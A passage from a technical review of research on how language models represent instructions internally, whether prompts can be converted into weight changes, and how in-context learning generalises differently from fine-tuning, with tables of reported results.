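With the last kind of text, the prompt still contains an instruction, so a head should make a difference only if it carries information about this particular task.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the real instructions after working out each task from examples. For each task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best. They then built the function vector from the 20 heads with the largest effects, following the original method but using unrelated text in place of the shuffled answers.

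They did this for 50 datasets, including capitals, antonyms and translations. In the best models, adding the vector to a bare query raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They used the same vector for every query in a task, so instructions, like demonstrations, produce a state that partly passes the removal and single-state tests. Using the five best instructions made this a fairly favourable test, since a user's own wording may work less well. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gained much less, apparently because the researchers added the vector at a depth that didn't suit that model.

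### Two sets of heads

The top attention heads for instructions and demonstrations were mostly different, so the two kinds of prompt may not lead to the same state. Of the 20 top heads for each, only 7 were shared in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. This is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one head on average. The top heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that more of the network contributes when the prompt is an instruction.

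Changing the format of the demonstrations seems to matter less. Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and still identified the same causal heads, even though those heads produce very different vectors in the two formats.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by taking the heads found with one kind of prompt and using their outputs on the other kind. The mixed vectors did worse than the regular ones, but the drop in performance was usually smaller with instruction heads and demonstration outputs than with the opposite combination. This is probably because the instruction heads also contribute slightly to learning from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads contribute less to following instructions. Vectors built from unrelated heads didn't help at all, so the asymmetry isn't just due to using the wrong heads.

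Adding both regular vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) reports a similar benefit in models that process images as well as text. Adding an instruction vector to the vector from examples reduced the number of examples needed and made the results steadier. The paper suggests that the instruction defines the task in general terms, while the examples clarify the format of the answer.

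This is plausible, but Davidson and colleagues found that in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both vectors. Part of the benefit must therefore come from a stronger intervention and not from extra information. They didn't determine how much.

### A state formed before the query

Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the prompt, after the model had read the query. Averaging over many queries removes most of what is specific to any one of them, but it doesn't show when the model forms the state. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for it earlier, at the last token of the instruction, which is usually a full stop. Because attention is masked, the state at that token can't depend on the query, which comes later.

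They used the versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, because its developers also released models from successive stages of training. Four of their eight tasks form two pairs with shared queries. Given an adjective, the model must state either its comparative or its antonym. Given an animal, it must state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. The researchers proceeded as follows:

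1. Run the model on the instruction and the query, and save the full stop's hidden state at each layer.
2. Run the model on the query alone, with a filler token in front of it.
3. Overwrite the filler's hidden state with the saved one, at one layer or at two layers together, and see how far the right answer rises in the ranking of possible next tokens.

The right answer rose most for certain pairs of layers. For the flying task, layers 3 and 7 of a 1-billion-parameter model had a much larger effect together than either had alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these instruction vectors "superadditive" because the combined effect of two layers was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

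Their main measure, the reciprocal rank, can produce such a pattern by itself. It is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. If each layer alone moves the right answer from 100th place to 10th, each raises the measure by 0.09, but if both together move it to first place, they raise it by 0.99. However, the researchers also found superadditivity in the raw scores that determine the ranking, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

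Another possible reason is that the query's tokens attend to the full stop at several layers. If an experimenter overwrites the full stop's vector only at layer 7, the earlier layers still read from a meaningless filler. The instruction's state would then consist of vectors from several layers, and inserting one would restore only part of it.

The states also differ by task. The researchers collected 200 rewordings of each instruction in the two pairs, and a simple classifier could identify the task from the state with more than 98% accuracy. That accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the state. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that when Gemma 3 models read demonstrations, the task's identity was readable at almost every formatting token, but a state that could make the model do the task in another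 run formed mostly at the token just before the answer.

The two studies seem to disagree about when the useful state forms, but they used different kinds of prompts and different methods. Li and colleagues inserted a state at only one layer at a time, so they could have missed an earlier state that has to be present at several layers.

Post-training seems mainly to improve the state a model forms from an instruction, rather than the layers that use that state. Base models already form a distinct state for each task, and several did much better when Davidson and colleagues added a vector from the post-trained version.

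### Selecting a pathway

Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from each token to the output in the 1-billion-parameter models to find out what the later layers do with an instruction's state. For a given input, each layer can be rewritten as a set of matrices, which may differ for another input. They multiplied these matrices along the strongest attention links and kept the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

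The last token of the instruction usually had the most such paths. The exception was the flying task, whose instruction asks whether the animal can fly and then, in a second sentence, asks for "yes" or "no". In that task, the full stop after the first sentence had the most paths, so the model seems to form a state as soon as the task is clear.

For different tasks, these paths ran through nearly the same heads in the earliest layers and different heads in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors are "circuit selectors", meaning they determine which of the model's pathways process the query.

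A layer with two units is enough to show how a vector can do this without changing any weight. Let $x$ be a query between 0 and 1, and let $s$ be a signal from the instruction:

$$\text{output} = 2\max(0,\,x+s-1) + 5\max(0,\,x-s).$$

If $s=1$, the second unit is off and the output is $2x$, and if $s=0$, the first unit is off and the output is $5x$. The signal changes the layer's multiplier without changing the stored numbers.

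The example also bears on whether such a rule acts as a rule or is read as content. As long as $s$ stays at 1, the layer doubles every query, just as a layer with the single weight 2 would, and no step compares the query with a description of doubling. An engineer could build $s$ into the biases and get the same results. But the layer needs $s$ as an input for every query, and it no longer follows the rule if $s$ is removed.

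A signal that selects a pathway therefore acts more like a rule than a premise. The stored weights supply the routine, which, as Carroll's regress shows, another line in the prompt could not do. But the signal is only the switch described earlier. It chooses between multiplying by 2 and multiplying by 5, which this layer could already do, and can't make the layer multiply by 3.

A result for function vectors also suggests that a state can trigger a task without containing a readable answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares what these vectors make a model do with what the logit lens can recover from them. The lens decodes hidden states as if they came from the last layer. On English-to-Spanish translation in a Gemma 2 model, the vectors scored 0.92 and the lens only 0.31. The information may still be present in a form the lens can't decode.

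The evidence for circuit selection in OLMo 2 is also indirect. Giving an antonym and giving a comparative require different computations somewhere in the model, so we'd expect different heads to be active in the later layers under almost any explanation. A more direct test would insert the antonym instruction's state into a run with the comparative instruction and check whether the later heads change along with the answer. Even if they did, the query's tokens would still have to attend to that state each time.

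### Negation in unseen sentences

Choosing between familiar routines is easier than applying a logical operation to a new sentence. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether a vector can carry over two parts of understanding negation: finding the negation word and finding its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

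The vectors in these experiments came from ten demonstrations, not from stated rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about instructions. The experiments used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, sentences from real reviews, and test sentences whose word combinations differed from those in the demonstrations. Vectors were inserted only for sentences that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations in the prompt.

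On these sentences, the vectors preserved most of the ability to find the negation word, with accuracy of up to about 90% for GPT-J and 80% for Qwen. Accuracy on scope ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the word was always "not", "no" or "n't", and a vector could succeed by triggering a search for one of these three. Long answers don't seem to fully explain the second result, because vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of the scope.

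Neither task requires the model to negate anything. Someone could mark the scope of "not" correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the sentence. The study shows that a vector can transfer a simple word search to new sentences, but it leaves open whether a vector can transfer logical negation.

### Conditions and competing rules

Most tasks used to test instruction vectors have one-word answers and a single rule for every query. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) covers a wider range, with vectors for constraints such as answering in a given format, using at most three sentences, or leaving out a particular word. These constraints apply to whole answers, but each is still a single rule without conditions. Few tests use conditional rules or several rules at once, and none of the studies discussed here extracts a vector from a stated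 rule with exceptions.

Some studies trace what happens inside a model while a more complicated rule remains in the prompt. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used the rule that the model should output "dog" if a number is greater than 5, and "cat" otherwise. They transplanted the last token's hidden state from one prompt to another, one layer at a time. Some of the source prompts had "dog" and "cat" swapped in the rule.

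Suppose the receiving prompt has the original rule and the number 8, so that its answer is "dog". The table shows the usual result in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

| Source of the inserted state | Condition in the source | Answer in the source | Answer after insertion at layers 20–22 | Answer after insertion at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
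| swapped rule, number 8 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| swapped rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

At layers 20 to 22, the inserted state seems to carry only whether the condition is true or false. In the last row, a state from a prompt whose answer was "dog" makes the model answer "cat", because the receiving prompt's rule gives "cat" when the condition is false. From layer 23 on, the state carries the answer itself.

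The model therefore tests the condition first, then uses the result to choose an answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar found much the same pattern in two other models, in six languages, and with a rule that had three possible outputs.

They also looked for a reusable state that determines whether the model gives the "if" answer or the "otherwise" answer. A direction they found by training could swap "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had almost no effect on another pair, "fox" and "owl", so it was tied to the particular words. The choice may still have a reusable form that their methods didn't detect.

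A model that used the rule as a premise would work in roughly this way, first checking whether the condition holds and then combining the result with the rest of the rule. But the model could also go through these two stages if it had set up a routine while reading the rule. The prompts also contained eight demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the rule the model got from its wording.

There is clearer evidence that models attend back to the rules when a prompt contains several. *A Implies B* (2024) studies problems in which the prompt gives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then some facts, and then asks for the truth value of C or E. It identifies four groups of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B. The first group finds the rule that the question is about, and the second passes that information to the token before the answer. The third finds the relevant fact, and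 the fourth chooses the first word of the proof.

One of the rule-finding heads placed more than 85% of its attention, on average, on the conclusion of the right rule. When only 13 heads kept their normal outputs and all the others were given outputs from a run with a different question, the model kept 94% of its preference for the right answer. When any one of the four groups was left out, most or all of that preference disappeared.

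The researchers call this "lazy" reasoning, because the heads become active mainly after the model processes the question. The instruction vectors in OLMo 2, by contrast, form before the query. This difference makes some sense, since a model with one instruction can prepare for it at once, while a model with two rules has no information yet about which it will need. But the search found these heads by changing the question, so it could only detect parts of the network that respond to it. The model may also process both rules in advance in ways that the search would miss.

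*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 11 types of logical rule. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. Information about each part of the prompt gathered at that part's last token, much as an instruction's state forms at the full stop. But the tokens that state the facts continued to affect the answer in the middle layers and, for two-step problems, in the late layers too. The analysis covered only problems that the models solved.

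In these experiments, models seem to use stated rules and facts as premises when the answer depends on combining them. The experiments don't show whether a compact state could replace the text. An experimenter could test this by instructing a model to name the currency for African countries and the capital for all others, saving the state at the instruction's full stop, and inserting that state in place of the instruction before new countries of both kinds. If the state carried only one of the two routines, the model would get one group of countries wrong.

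The closest results with demonstrations aren't encouraging. When Li and colleagues used prompts that required a different task for each word in a list, the vector from just before the answer supported only the first task. The states for the later tasks formed at the commas, just before the model needed them, but inserting the comma states alone didn't fully restore performance on those tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the full state is spread over the commas and the token just before the answer.

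## Replacing a prompt with a fixed weight change

An experimenter has to insert a function vector or an instruction vector at the right token in every run, whereas a saved weight change stays in the model. If someone could compute one such change from "Map a country to its capital", they could delete the prompt and the model would still answer with capitals in every later conversation. A token patch can't do this because it is exact for only one token.

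### An exact conversion for linearised attention

For one kind of transformer, an exact change of this sort exists. In masked linear attention, the fast weight matrix that the prompt builds up doesn't depend on later tokens, so Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, compute it once and store it as a new parameter $B$. If $K'$ and $V'$ contain the prompt's keys and values, the layer's output for the later tokens is

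$$Q\,(K^TV + B), \qquad B = K'^TV'.$$

Changing the existing matrices can't reproduce the effect of $B$, as Chen and colleagues show with an input of all zeros. $W_K$ and $W_V$ only multiply the input, so the key-value matrix is also zero whatever their values, but the prompt would still contribute $K'^TV'$. For the same reason, no $w$ makes $wx$ equal to $2x+3$ for every $x$.

The conversion runs the prompt through the model once and saves a separate $B$ at each attention layer. The new parameters add about 1% to the model's size.

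Chen and colleagues tested a 12-layer model on strings of letters. Within each string, each of five trigger letters is always followed by the same letter, but these successors differ from string to string, so the model has to get them from the context. It predicted them with 99.95% accuracy with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% when a fixed weight change replaced the prompt.

This passes the single-state and persistence tests perfectly. But $B$ is the prompt's fast weight matrix stored elsewhere, so a rule can pass both tests without changing how the model uses that matrix.

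Softmax attention doesn't allow this. Linearised attention replaces the softmax term $e^{q^Tk}$ with a product $\phi(q)^T\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ turns a vector into a list of features. The factor $\phi(q)$ then comes out of the sum over the prompt's tokens and leaves one fixed matrix. For single numbers, the softmax term is

$$e^{qk} = 1 + qk + \frac{(qk)^2}{2} + \frac{(qk)^3}{6} + \dots,$$

so separating $q$ from $k$ exactly would take infinitely many features. Chen and colleagues used a finite list for GPT-2. Deleting the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56%, and the conversion reduced this error to 9.17%. In one example, they converted a sentence about Bill Gates's birthplace. GPT-2 then continued "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, whereas without the conversion it named a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the context survived, but more than half of the error remained.

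### Fitting one patch to many queries

Dherin and colleagues keep softmax attention and look for a single MLP change that approximates many token patches at once. They take a calibration set of $K$ queries and compute the attention output for each, without the prompt ($a_k$) and with it ($a_k+\delta_k$). The thought patch is the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|Ma_k - W_1\delta_k\|^2.$$

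Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give the solution:

$$M = \Bigl(\sum_k W_1\delta_k a_k^T\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k a_ka_k^T\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The best fixed weight change is unique only if the vectors $a_k$ span the whole space. The residual connection also needs a correction, and the best fixed vector for this correction is the average of the $\delta_k$.

In the earlier two-by-two example, the prompt added $(0,2)$ to the attention output of every query, and no single matrix could reproduce that addition for $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Least squares gives a matrix with 4/3 in both bottom entries. This matrix adds 1.33 to the second coordinate for the first two queries and 2.67 for the third, whereas the prompt adds 2 for each. For a new query with attention output $(1,-1)$, it adds nothing. The average vector matches the prompt's addition exactly in this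 example, but it corrects only the residual route.

Dherin and colleagues tested thought patches on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, using calibration sets of 1 to 100 queries and 100 held-out queries. With few calibration queries, the patch fitted those queries but did poorly on the held-out ones. The gap narrowed as the calibration set grew, and the error on held-out queries approached that of the model with its full prompt. This result was not guaranteed, unlike the existence of a token patch. It means that the prompt's contribution in this model is close to a linear function of the attention output, at least for queries like those in the calibration set.

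### Gemma 3 without its instructions

Mazzawi and colleagues extended the method to a language model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, and to rules stated in words:

1. Run the model on the instruction, an input and the answer, and save the attention outputs at every layer.
2. Run it on the input and answer alone, and compare the attention outputs at the first layer.
3. Fit a vector and matrices to the differences, add them to that layer's weights, and repeat for the next layer with the changes so far in place.

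For most tasks they used only five or ten examples.

| Task | With the instruction | Patched, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French words to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The rows use different measures, so the losses aren't directly comparable. The arithmetic result is the best score across ten fitting steps on 20 test problems. The translation scores measure how close the answer's meaning is to that of the right word, so 92.7% isn't the share of words translated correctly. Capitals had to match exactly.

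The patch kept about 60% of the prompted accuracy on capitals. This loss is surprising because the capitals are already stored in the model's weights, and the patch only has to make the model output them. In GPT-J, a function vector recovered 83% of the capitals that GPT-J got right with demonstrations. The models and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that a fixed state can do better than this patch. One possible reason is that a function vector acts only at the end of the prompt, while the patch also changes how the model processes the country's name.

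The dictionary results show a clearer weakness. The 91% comes from repeating the questions used for fitting, which contained phrases such as "the value of M["key"] is". The researchers also tried new wordings, such as asking what M stores under a key.

| Dictionary entries | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
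| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. They don't report how the prompted model handles the new wordings, so those questions may be somewhat harder even with the prompt. But we would expect overfitting from the formula for $M$. Gemma's attention outputs have over a thousand entries, and short questions built from a few templates are unlikely to span a space of that size. The fit then leaves $M$ undetermined in many directions, and a new wording can move the attention output into them. The patch contains only the dictionary information that the fitting questions drew on, whereas a model with the dictionary in its prompt can look up an entry for each new question.

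### Training a model to behave as if prompted

A thought patch tries to reproduce internal vectors. Context distillation instead trains the weights to reproduce the prompted model's outputs. The model with the prompt $D$ acts as the teacher, and a copy without it, the student, learns new weights $\theta'$ that minimise the average over many queries of

$$\text{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid D,\text{query})\;\|\;p_{\theta'}(\text{answer}\mid\text{query})\bigr).$$

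The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they agree.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, show how much the choice of training queries matters. They distilled passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, into the weights of Gemma 2 2B and asked one question about each passage. When they trained on that same question, the distilled model reached 98.8% of the score of a model with the passage in its prompt. When they trained on other questions generated from the passage, it reached only 50.6% with 20 questions and 65.0% with 100. Training on the test question makes weights for one query, as a token patch does. The distilled model did much worse when its weights had to be fixed before the test question was known.

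Distillation works better for a general instruction than for the details of a passage. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers put before a conversation. In their method, the student model writes its own answers without the prompt, and a teacher model that sees the prompt provides the target probabilities for each token. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Its score without the prompt rose to 71.0% after ordinary distillation and 76.3% after the new method.

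A perfect copy of the teacher would have scored 66.4%, so the student must have learned something besides the prompt's effect. The student trained on thousands of answers to questions from the same dataset, which probably gave it practice at the task. The result shows that a model can do a prompted task very well with a weight change in place of the prompt. It is weaker evidence that weights can encode the prompt's rule, because the test questions closely resembled the training questions.

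### Networks that turn text into weight changes

Distilling each new text separately with 100 generated questions took Charakorn and colleagues more than ten minutes per passage. They therefore trained a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a text and outputs a weight change in one pass. The change is a LoRA adapter, a matrix $BA$ whose narrow factors keep its rank low. They trained the hypernetwork on millions of texts, with distillation as the objective. For a new SQuAD passage, it produced an adapter in under a tenth of a second and reached 86.6% of the prompted score. Distillation with 100 questions reached 65.0% on the same test. Training on many kinds of question evidently made up for having no questions about the new passage.

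Similar systems differ mainly in how they read the text. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add trained memory tokens to the text, and a small transformer converts the hidden states of these tokens into an adapter. According to *Latent Merger* (2026), hypernetworks can also start from a task description or a set of examples. The paper's method merges the internal codes of several documents before decoding them into one adapter.

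CLIK, which generates all layers of the adapter together, has the strongest results among these systems. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built it for Qwen3-4B and retrained the two earlier systems on the same model and data. The scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer.

| Questions | No passage | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK | Passage in the prompt |
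|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| ROPES | 35.6 | 12.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 65.2 |
| Average of six datasets | 16.8 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 30.0 | 50.4 |

Doc-to-LoRA did much worse here than in its developers' tests, mostly because it gave long answers. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the reference words, close to CLIK's 82%. The gap between CLIK and the prompted model is widest on HotpotQA, where answers require combining several facts.

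Zhong and colleagues also made pairs of passages that differed in one invented fact. With the passage in its prompt, Qwen gave the right version 93.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for CLIK. For passages about fictional entities, the figures were 91.4% and 67.4%. Each adapter is fixed before any question is asked, so these results show that a single weight change can partly replace the passage in the prompt.

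These systems mostly store facts, and storing a rule may be harder. Charakorn and colleagues tried something closer to an instruction by converting the question into weights and leaving the passage in the prompt. The model's answers still contained 59% of the words in the reference answers, but they were very long even though the questions came with an instruction to output only the answer. The hypernetwork had never been trained on this kind of input, so a system built for instructions might do better.

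### What persistence costs

Any of these changes passes the persistence test once someone saves it. An engineer or a program other than the model has to make the change. A saved change also stays active when it is irrelevant. Charakorn and colleagues converted the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into an adapter and asked SQuAD questions without their passages. The score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. They suspect that their hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the converted text. Zhong and colleagues found milder side effects. With adapters made from unrelated passages, all three systems kept more than 95% of their accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

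Amending a saved weight change is also difficult, whereas a user can amend a prompt by adding a line. When Zhong and colleagues tried to update an existing CLIK adapter from only the latest turn of a conversation, the SQuAD score fell from 46.3 to 25.2. CLIK was not trained to read its own adapters, so this result shows a limit of that system, not of weights in general. Regenerating the adapter from the whole text worked, but this requires keeping the text.

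Restoring the original prompt after distillation can also hurt performance. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models and found that restoring the prompts lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 set-ups. Before distillation, a medical system prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. Afterwards, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and 15.7% of the answers it got right without the prompt became wrong with it. In one text game, 41.2% of wins became losses when the prompt was restored, but the models played with some randomness, so some wins would also have become losses in a second game without the prompt.

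The trained weight change and the prompt evidently affect the model in different ways, and their effects can conflict. If distillation had simply moved the instruction into the weights, repeating it in the prompt should have been harmless. But ordinary distillation never trains the student with the prompt present. When Wang and colleagues added a training term that rewards the same output with and without the prompt, the share of overturned medical answers fell to 1.6%. A model could meet that requirement because its weights now produce the prompt's effect, or because it has learned to ignore the prompt.

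## What models infer from text in the prompt and from text they were trained on

A model with a saved weight change may keep answering with capitals without the prompt, but still fail on the reverse question, such as "Cairo is the capital of". The saved change can reproduce the prompt's answers to one kind of question without letting the model draw the other conclusions that the prompt allows. Checking whether the model can draw those conclusions is another way to test whether reading a statement works like training on it.

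If in-context learning worked like fine-tuning, a model should be able to make the same inferences after fine-tuning on a statement as it can with the statement in its prompt. Comparing the two also tests whether the model can use the statement flexibly, because reversing a statement or combining it with another is a typical use of a premise.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact had 30 wordings, which all put the name first for some facts and the description first for others. When the name had come first in training, the largest model correctly answered 50% of new questions that gave the name and none that gave the description. When the description had come first, it correctly answered 96.7% of questions in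 the trained order and 0.1% in reverse. When asked for a name in the reverse order, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on more facts and wordings didn't help, nor did including other facts in both orders.

GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed the fact almost every time when it was in the prompt. The test was easy because the prompt contained only the relevant fact and three solved examples, but fine-tuned models failed the same questions completely.

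Another of their experiments used something closer to a stated rule. They fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions, worded either as "Answer [question] with [answer]" or as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For most of the instructions, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. For the rest, the models gave the required answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it put the answer first. The two wordings express the same rule, so the models seem to have learned which words follow which.

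The outer products in a gradient step suggest why. Let the name be $A=(1,0)$ and the description $B=(0,1)$. Learning to produce $B$ from $A$ adds a multiple of

$$BA^T=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

which turns $A$ into $B$ but turns $B$ into $(0,0)$. The reverse question needs $AB^T$, whose only nonzero entry is at the top right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves that part of the matrix at zero. In a prompt, on the other hand, the name and the description are both present as tokens, so attention can find the description and copy the name from beside it.

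Failing to reverse a statement isn't always a mistake, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B" (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). But the celebrity reversals were valid, because each description was meant to fit only one person.

### Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented words

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematic. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents. Most of the datasets used invented words, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in earlier training. They checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

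| Text | What the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fictional celebrities, name first | the name from the description | near perfect with the prompt, near zero after fine-tuning |
| "femp are more dangerous than glon" | whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | how troff and yomp are related | prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
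| a single fact about a category, naming its parent category | everything else that follows about it | hard for both, prompt barely better |

The near-zero score for celebrities somewhat exaggerates the gap. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description.

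The smaller gap for comparisons may instead understate the advantage of prompting. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model did much worse on them too, so the invented words in the comparisons may have made prompting less effective.

The fine-tuned models probably beat chance on syllogisms through simple association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using logic. This shortcut fails for "some", because even if some X are Y and some Y are Z, it may be that no X are Z.

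The last row comes from a larger body of invented knowledge, with 110 categories described in 2,200 short articles. Here fine-tuned models got some reversals right, perhaps because other sentences supported them. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some basis for guessing that eagles are a type of bird. Prompting still gave better results on reversals and syllogisms. But on some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so putting a statement in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can reason from it.

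### An invented procedure

Lampinen and colleagues also tried something more like a rule, an operation on formulas that they call the "derivatoid". It turns $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep", and if $du$ and $dv$ are the derivatoids of $u$ and $v$, it turns $u\times v$ into $v\times u + du\times dv$. The derivatoid of $35^x\sin x$ is therefore

$$\sin x\cdot 35^x + x^{35}\,\text{meep}(x).$$

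The model saw worked examples of some combinations, such as exponentials times polynomials, and then had to transform other combinations. Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. More examples steadily improved fine-tuning but made little difference to prompting.

Both methods handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones. So the fine-tuned model could also recombine the parts of the procedure, and the main advantage of prompting was that it needed fewer examples. This result is weaker evidence than the reversals for a difference in kind between prompting and fine-tuning. It is also preliminary, because the researchers used only three training sets of each size and scored answers by their overlap with the correct text. In addition, the model learned the procedure from demonstrations, not from a rule stated in words.

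### Rules from the weights, examples from the prompt

An earlier study, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), found almost the opposite pattern. It used a test in which only one of two features determines the label. For example, a red circle and a red square are both "dax", and a blue square is "wug". A learner who has found the simplest rule goes by colour and labels a blue circle "wug". A learner who compares the blue circle with the examples finds it as similar to the red circle as to the blue square, and is equally likely to give either label.

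Small transformers that had learned the labels in training always followed a simple rule. When similar transformers got the examples in their prompts instead, they were split evenly between the two labels. If "working like a weight" means generalising by a simple rule, these prompts worked neither like weights nor like stated rules.

The split isn't built into the architecture. When Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts that could only be solved by rule, it also followed rules from new prompts. Without such training, a language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-like in this test, but one with 1 billion was not. Chan and colleagues suggest that the structure of natural language teaches large models to look for rules in their prompts. A model therefore learns how to use its prompt, which may also be why the smaller Gemini had trouble with syllogisms.

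### Newer models in 2026

The gap on reversals persists in newer models. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, 2026) repeated the celebrity experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also trained the model to produce the celebrities' names at random, so that no name would be unfamiliar as an answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still failed on reversals, even with 16 attempts per question. It did best when the facts were in its prompt.

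They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to reason in writing before it answers. This brought it close to the prompted model on syllogisms but helped much less with the celebrities. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model recalled celebrities and their descriptions one by one, looking for a match. It recalled each fact in the order it had learned, name first, and never reversed one. This search works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls its description correctly.

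In this kind of reasoning, the model writes what it knows into its context and then works from that text. Retrieving the original document also puts the information in the context. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that training on a text mainly stores what helps with the task at hand, so a fact that the text only implies may not be available for a different task later. When their system put the relevant training text back in the context, models could use it for many of the tasks they had failed. Their system always retrieved the right text, whereas a real system would have to find it.

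The failures may also depend on where in the network a fact is available. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes models' failure to combine two trained facts to a mismatch between layers, in which the lower layers supply information in a form that the upper layers haven't learned to reason with. Training the upper layers further on single facts, presented as hidden states, substantially improved models' ability to combine two facts, even though this training included no examples of doing so.

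### Writing the consequences into the training data

If fine-tuning on a statement doesn't teach a model its consequences, one can add those consequences to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training text in its prompt and write down rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which required no information beyond what the text implied. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text plus these additions. This closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, and the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one on many of the tests.

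An older remedy is to train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

The best evidence on rules stated in words comes from *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025), which tested models on 75 pieces of invented news. In one, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion or more weights usually answered questions about such consequences correctly when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after fine-tuning on it.

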